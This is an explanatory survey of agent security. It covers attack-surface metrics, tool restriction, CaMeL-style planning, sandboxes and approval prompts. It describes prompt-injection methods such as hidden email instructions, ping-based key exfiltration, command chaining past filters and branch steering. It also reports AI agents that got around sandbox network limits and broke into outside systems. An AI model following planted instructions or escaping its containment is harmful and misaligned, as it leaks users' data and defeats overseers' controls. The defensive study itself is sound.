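PED = min dist(u, π)

In the expenses agent, a hotel's email influences the model and the model runs a shell command, so the distance is 2. If the employee must approve each command, the distance is 3. *SoK* interprets a greater distance as more barriers to an attack, but by default each arrow counts as one, so an employee who approves everything adds as much distance as one who reads every command. An agent with one route of length 2 also scores the same as an agent with 50 such routes.

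The limited evidence on distance comes from work on a related question. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested planted instructions at five points in 20 scenarios. Over the first three points, the odds of a successful attack fell by about two-thirds for each turn the instructions were delayed. This doesn't establish that distance protects an agent, because a later instruction doesn't necessarily have more barriers to pass. Some agents may also have finished their task before reaching the instruction, since every scenario in which attacks worked at two points needed at least two tool calls.

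Other researchers look for attack routes in an agent's code. *AgentXploit* (2026) defines an attack path as a feasible chain from a value the attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. *AgentLens* (2026) also accounts for safeguards along the path. In one coding agent, it found a setting that switched off the check on one model's output before a second model edited the code. A count of the agent's tools would not reflect that setting.

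This kind of analysis is fast enough to use before every release. The software in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) analyzed 67 real agent projects (37,542 source files) in 50.8 minutes. It can also rule out routes, such as when the code replaces an outside value with a fixed one before using it. But *AgentXploit* cautions that access to the code alone doesn't show that an attack will work.

Paths are most informative when developers fix the order of the steps. The expenses agent's model can read any input and then call any tool, so nearly every input has a short path to nearly every action. A path analysis of such an agent would mostly confirm this, unless the harness puts a check between the model and its tools. Having so many possible paths also makes it hard to find the entry point after an attack.

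### Measuring behavior

Most of the other metrics in *SoK* require the agent to run:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of all actions that comply with policy |
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions outside the agent's assigned role |
| Retrieval risk score | Average risk of the documents retrieved, weighted by how much the agent relies on each |
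| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected spending that an attacker can cause in a fixed time |
| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the affected installations have a fix |

Developers can obtain most of these figures from trials before release, but they can measure patch half-life only after someone discloses a flaw. The choice between similar metrics can greatly change the result. If an agent takes 100 actions in each of ten scenarios and breaks a policy once in each, its policy adherence rate, measured per action, is 99%, but its unsafe action rate, measured per scenario, is 100%.

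The unsafe action rate is close to the attack success rate when the scenarios contain attacks. Unlike the static scores, it reflects the model's resistance, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. *SoK* recommends running each scenario several times and counting it as unsafe if any run fails, since a real attacker can also try again. It presents the metrics as proposals and includes a conceptual design for software to collect them.

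Nobody seems to have published a test that settles which of the static scores predict attacks. Researchers would have to score a varied set of agents before deployment, attack them all with equal effort, and compare the scores with the results. A public competition like Gray Swan's can supply hundreds of thousands of attempts within weeks, so they wouldn't have to wait for real attackers.

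## How far can an agent's attack surface be reduced?

Developers can shrink an attack surface without measuring it precisely. In a 2004 article, Howard set three aims: run less code by default, let fewer untrusted users reach the code that does run, and limit the damage if an attacker exploits it. All three apply to agents, but each takes away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

### Running less code by default

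Under Howard's 80/20 rule, a vendor should consider turning off any feature that fewer than 80% of customers use, and make it easy to turn back on. Microsoft turned off more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003. It also removed the POSIX subsystem, which Howard had never known anyone to use.

An agent's tools are like the features of other software, so removing those it doesn't need reduces its attack surface. The expenses agent has to read mail, open receipts and fill in a form, but it doesn't need a shell for most claims. Removing the shell takes away every program the agent could run through it, including those that can send data out. However, the agent can then no longer run a command to convert a receipt in an unusual format, so the employee has to do it. The agent can also still send data out by uploading files through the browser.

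Some developers keep the shell and block dangerous commands instead, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) explains why this is unreliable. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code let an agent run a forbidden command by joining it to a harmless one, because the harness checked only the first part of the combined command against its list. An agent allowed to run Python can also open a forbidden file from a Python program, which a filter on shell commands doesn't examine.

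Even a harmless-looking command can leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. The harness required approval for many commands that contact other computers, but not for ping. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name of the computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

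Replacing the shell with narrow operations is safer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and must save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. With a general code interpreter, the agent can sort and filter the entries freely, but it can also write an invented entry straight to the file. The developers could instead provide one tool that takes a paper's identifier, fetches the entry from DBLP and saves it. The agent then can't save an invented entry, but it also can't write a program to find the earliest paper, so the model has to read the entries one by one.

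The same change to the expenses agent would replace the browser with the expense-claims API, which already checks every field. The agent could still submit a wrong amount, but it couldn't upload the receipts folder to a stranger's site. This works only where an API exists, and many people want a computer-use agent for sites that have no API.

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, a system designed to keep the flexibility of code. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it can have. A program that would write directly to the bibliography file has the wrong type, so ELBA rejects it before it runs. They tested ELBA on AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks with four recent models. The standard attacks all failed even without ELBA's security policies, so they simulated a worst case in which any part of the agent that read a planted instruction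 followed it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

The policies also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, the agent running Claude Opus 4.8 completed 557 of 735 tasks without them and 312 with them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports better results from its own tests of a similar system, which was about as useful as CaMeL, the defense discussed below, and allowed only one successful attack. That attack did little harm, since the agent still booked the right hotel, though it quoted planted reviews that recommended another.

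### Letting in fewer sources

Howard's second aim is to keep a feature running but restrict who can reach it. When Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default, home computers could no longer share files and printers. Microsoft then opened the necessary ports only to computers on the same local network, which restored sharing while still blocking connections from the internet.

For an agent, the equivalent is a list of permitted sources, such as the trusted senders in Meta's example of an email assistant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry summary of practices, also suggests a list of approved recipients for outgoing messages. Google's Chrome browser has a similar control, Agent Origin Sets, that limits which websites an agent can read or change.

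The employee could limit the expenses agent to mail from the company's travel agency and three hotel chains. Most strangers could then no longer put text in front of the model. But the agent would also miss a receipt from a taxi firm the employee had never used before, and somebody would have to keep the list of allowed senders up to date.

A permitted source can still carry an attacker's text. An attacker may post a guest review on the hotel's website, send a message that the travel agency forwards, or break into either company's email account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

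### Can the model do the filtering?

Limiting an agent to a list of sources would matter less if its model could reliably ignore strangers' instructions in whatever it read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way around defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

Researchers spent years training image-recognition models to resist manipulated pictures, and attackers repeatedly defeated the defenses. The same has happened so far with language models. Besides this history, the paper gives two reasons to expect attackers to keep succeeding. Natural language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user has authorized. Small changes in wording can also change a model's behavior, so attackers can search for wording that gets the behavior they want. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can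 develop text that gets past both.

This is an extrapolation, not a proof. Chen and colleagues' training method shows that developers can make attacks much harder, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because some attacks still succeeded. The paper accepts that more robust models help and argues only against relying on them alone. That weaker claim is easier to defend, because no test could confirm that a model resists every attack.

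The paper therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing rules in the software around it. It compares that software to an operating system, which has to stay secure whatever an individual program tries to do.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, follows this approach. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

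In the expenses task, the planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It never receives an email, a receipt or a web page. Before the agent opens anything, the planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version for one hotel bill might be:

```
mail = find_mail("hotel bill", "last week")
claim = read_text(mail, "amount, date, currency")
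submit_claim(claim, mail.attachment)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the hotel's email and stores it under the name "mail", without showing it to the planner.
2. It gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an amount, a date and a currency.
3. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The amount's label records that it came from an email.
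4. Before each tool call, it runs a security policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, the values and their labels. The policy either allows the call or refuses it. For example, the company could refuse to send receipts to any address taken from an email.

Suppose the email contains the hidden line about uploading the receipts folder to a "verification" site. The planner never reads it. The quarantined model reads it and may even treat it as an instruction, but it can only return an amount, a date and a currency. The program has no step for uploading the folder, and the email can't add one.

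CaMeL stops emails, files and web pages from determining the agent's actions, but they can still supply false values, such as a wrong amount for the hotel bill.

Because the plan exists before the agent does anything, other software can inspect it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program against rules about the order of events, such as requiring the employee's approval before submission. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an explanation and can try again before the agent has spent money on model calls or changed anything.

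### What CaMeL costs

Few attacks succeed against CaMeL, but it prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might.

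On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planners are less affected by not seeing the data. But these tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so they measure only the loss from planning first.

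Policies add a further cost. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, alongside the researchers' own agent, Randori:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The policies prevented one more successful attack here and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. This comparison understates their value, because planning first had already defeated most of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that the planner would never have included for that task. Policies matter in the remaining third, where the plan already includes a tool the attacker can use, such as one for sending money.

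*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss. In an adapted run on all of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system the paper introduces, completed 59.

CaMeL has the most trouble when the agent must read its data to find out what to do. According to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), an earlier evaluation found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks. This is probably because the planner can't revise its program in response to what the agent finds. A request to "follow the steps in the finance department's email" would have the same problem.

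Randori recovers some of these tasks by letting the planner approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the planner can declare that the payment details may come from that file. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited such an exception. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent made that payment. Labels can't prevent this, because the false request comes from the file the user told the agent to use.

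A planner can also undo the separation by accident. In one banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would run whichever tool was named in the file. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill et al. planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the applicants' details to an outside address. They then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie. The coordinating agent got the details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send the summary.

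The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker. The harnesses that He and colleagues attacked had a similar flaw, relabeling text from a file as a user's message.

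The researchers' solution sends instructions and data separately. The notification agent's planner receives "send this summary to Julie" and the name of a variable, but not the summary itself. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. With this change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

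### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL's planner needs information about what each tool does. This is easy to provide for a tool called "submit_claim" but hard for a mouse click, which might submit or delete a claim depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that control a screen.

The planner writes a program with branches for the situations it predicts. For example, the program might check whether the browser is open, whether a cookie notice is covering the page and whether the claim form has loaded. At each check, a quarantined model describes the screenshot, and a second quarantined call compares the description with the planner's prediction and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. When the agent needs to click a button, a quarantined model finds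 the button's coordinates.

These programs are much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7. About half of each program consists of fallbacks that the agent doesn't use in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection, it completed 62 (57%) with it within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate matters more to an employee who needs one claim filed correctly, because repeated attempts help only if something can recognize the successful one and undo the others.

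The loss was less severe for UI-TARS, a small open model. It completed 60 of 339 tasks without protection. With protection and the help of a more capable planner, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. Protection also increased token use to 1.88 times the original amount.

An attacker can't add a new action to the program but may be able to control which of its branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. As defenses, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first. Neither reliably stopped the attacks, and stricter checks also blocked harmless actions. CaMeL's policies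 are hard to apply here because they would have to allow or block a click based on its coordinates.

### Limiting what a misled agent can reach

Howard's third aim covers the case where an attacker has succeeded. One tool he worked on needed a dangerous Windows privilege, the right to read every file for backups. The built-in SYSTEM account had that privilege and many others, including administrator rights. Howard instead ran the tool under an account that had only the backup privilege.

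A company could similarly give the expenses agent its own account on the laptop, with access to the receipts folder and little else. The kernel would block the agent from opening the employee's payslips or saved passwords, whatever commands the model issued. The employee would have to share each new folder the agent needed. The protection would weaken if people kept adding permissions without removing them, as the engineers at Tymshare found when they gave their compiler one permission too many.

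The browser needs separate treatment because its cookies let the agent act as the employee on other sites. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. This protects the employee's mail and bank accounts, but the agent can't file a claim on a site that requires a login.

One-time access is less restrictive. The agent receives permission for one task and loses it when the task ends, so an attacker who steals a credential has little time to use it. One-time access is inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, and it doesn't prevent an attack during the task. The Forum still regards permissions that change with each task as a research problem.

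Developers can also keep the credential out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic did in its hosted agent service. But if the agent can make requests through another program that holds the credential, an attacker may still be able to misuse the credential without copying it.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts whole processes, so it can close the gap that Li and colleagues found between an agent's file tools and its shell. In Claude Code, users choose which files and internet domains shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic adds that the limits also apply to any program a command starts. A Python script written by the agent therefore can't open a forbidden file either.

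This sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) operate outside it, according to Anthropic's comparison of sandboxing methods. Other methods isolate all of Claude Code. Anthropic's Cowork product goes further and, as Willison notes, runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Stronger isolation protects more of the laptop, but the user has to give the agent access to any outside files and programs it needs.

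Network limits are harder to set because the expenses agent has to send receipts somewhere. The employee could allow only the claims site and the company's mail server. That would stop an upload to the "verification" site, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can use a permitted email service to send confidential data in a plausible message. Claude Code's built-in filter checks only the name of the requested site and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If a permitted site lets anyone open an account, the agent could upload the employee's files to the attacker's account there.

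Pirch and colleagues tested how well such boundaries work in practice. They tried 16 attacks on four agents, mostly with the recommended settings. The attacker had either installed a malicious skill or had permission to send the agent messages. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature:

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on the sandbox |
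|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a priority | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Small code base, sandbox turned on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

The five attacks in the last column included stealing credentials and changing the agent's own program files. Sandboxes stopped nearly all of them, and Pirch and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to minor mistakes. IronClaw also benefited from Howard's first aim, since four attacks needed features it didn't have.

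A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate the people and skills that share the agent. In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to outsiders. NemoClaw's network filter blocked requests to arbitrary websites, but the attacker could still send messages through the chat service the agent was supposed to use.

Pirch and colleagues tested the software around the model, so they used a cooperative model and didn't measure how often a model would refuse. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, some after rewording. They argue that a system should be secure by default, because ordinary users can't be expected to know which settings to change.

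Even experts can leave gaps in the boundaries that isolate an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker directing them, got around limits on their internet access. The agents were running in separate sandboxes with some safeguards switched off, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which they used to exchange messages and contact outside computers. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

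The paper argues that the incident resulted from an incomplete boundary, which blocked direct connections but not indirect ones through the package service, rather than from a general inability of sandboxes to contain capable models. That explanation fits the facts, but a complete boundary is difficult to build because every shared service needs the same scrutiny as the agent's own tools. A boundary also depends on its configuration. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected its test environments to the open internet while Claude had been told it had no internet access.

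### Asking the user

An approval prompt requires the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This doesn't remove any entry points, but it can stop an attacker's text from leading directly to an upload or a payment. Reviewing each request takes the user's time, and the protection fails if the user approves a harmful action.

Users often can't tell what they are approving. Zhou and colleagues describe a single Claude Code prompt that covers changing to a deeply nested folder, editing a timeout setting, running tests and saving the output to a dated log file. Users are more likely to think in terms of files, such as "the agent may change anything in this folder", than to check each part of the command.

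Frequent prompts make this worse. After approving 50 harmless commands, a user may approve the next one without reading it, a problem called approval fatigue. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this habit and people's tendency to grant more access than a task needs. The Frontier Model Forum says that prompts that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

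Approval fatigue also makes claims about usefulness harder to assess. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* describes a system that asks the user before it discloses private information. On AgentDojo, the system completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. A real user who approved everything would lose much of the protection, and one who refused some requests might see more tasks fail.

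Sandboxes can reduce the number of permission requests a user sees, which makes each remaining request more likely to matter. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can run commands inside its sandbox without asking, and notifies the user when it tries to reach something outside.

For the expenses agent, the most useful prompt would come just before submission and show the amount, the receipt and the destination. The employee could compare the amount with the receipt and notice an unfamiliar web address. Checking one claim takes a few seconds, but with 40 claims after a long trip, the employee would do much of the checking that the agent was supposed to save.
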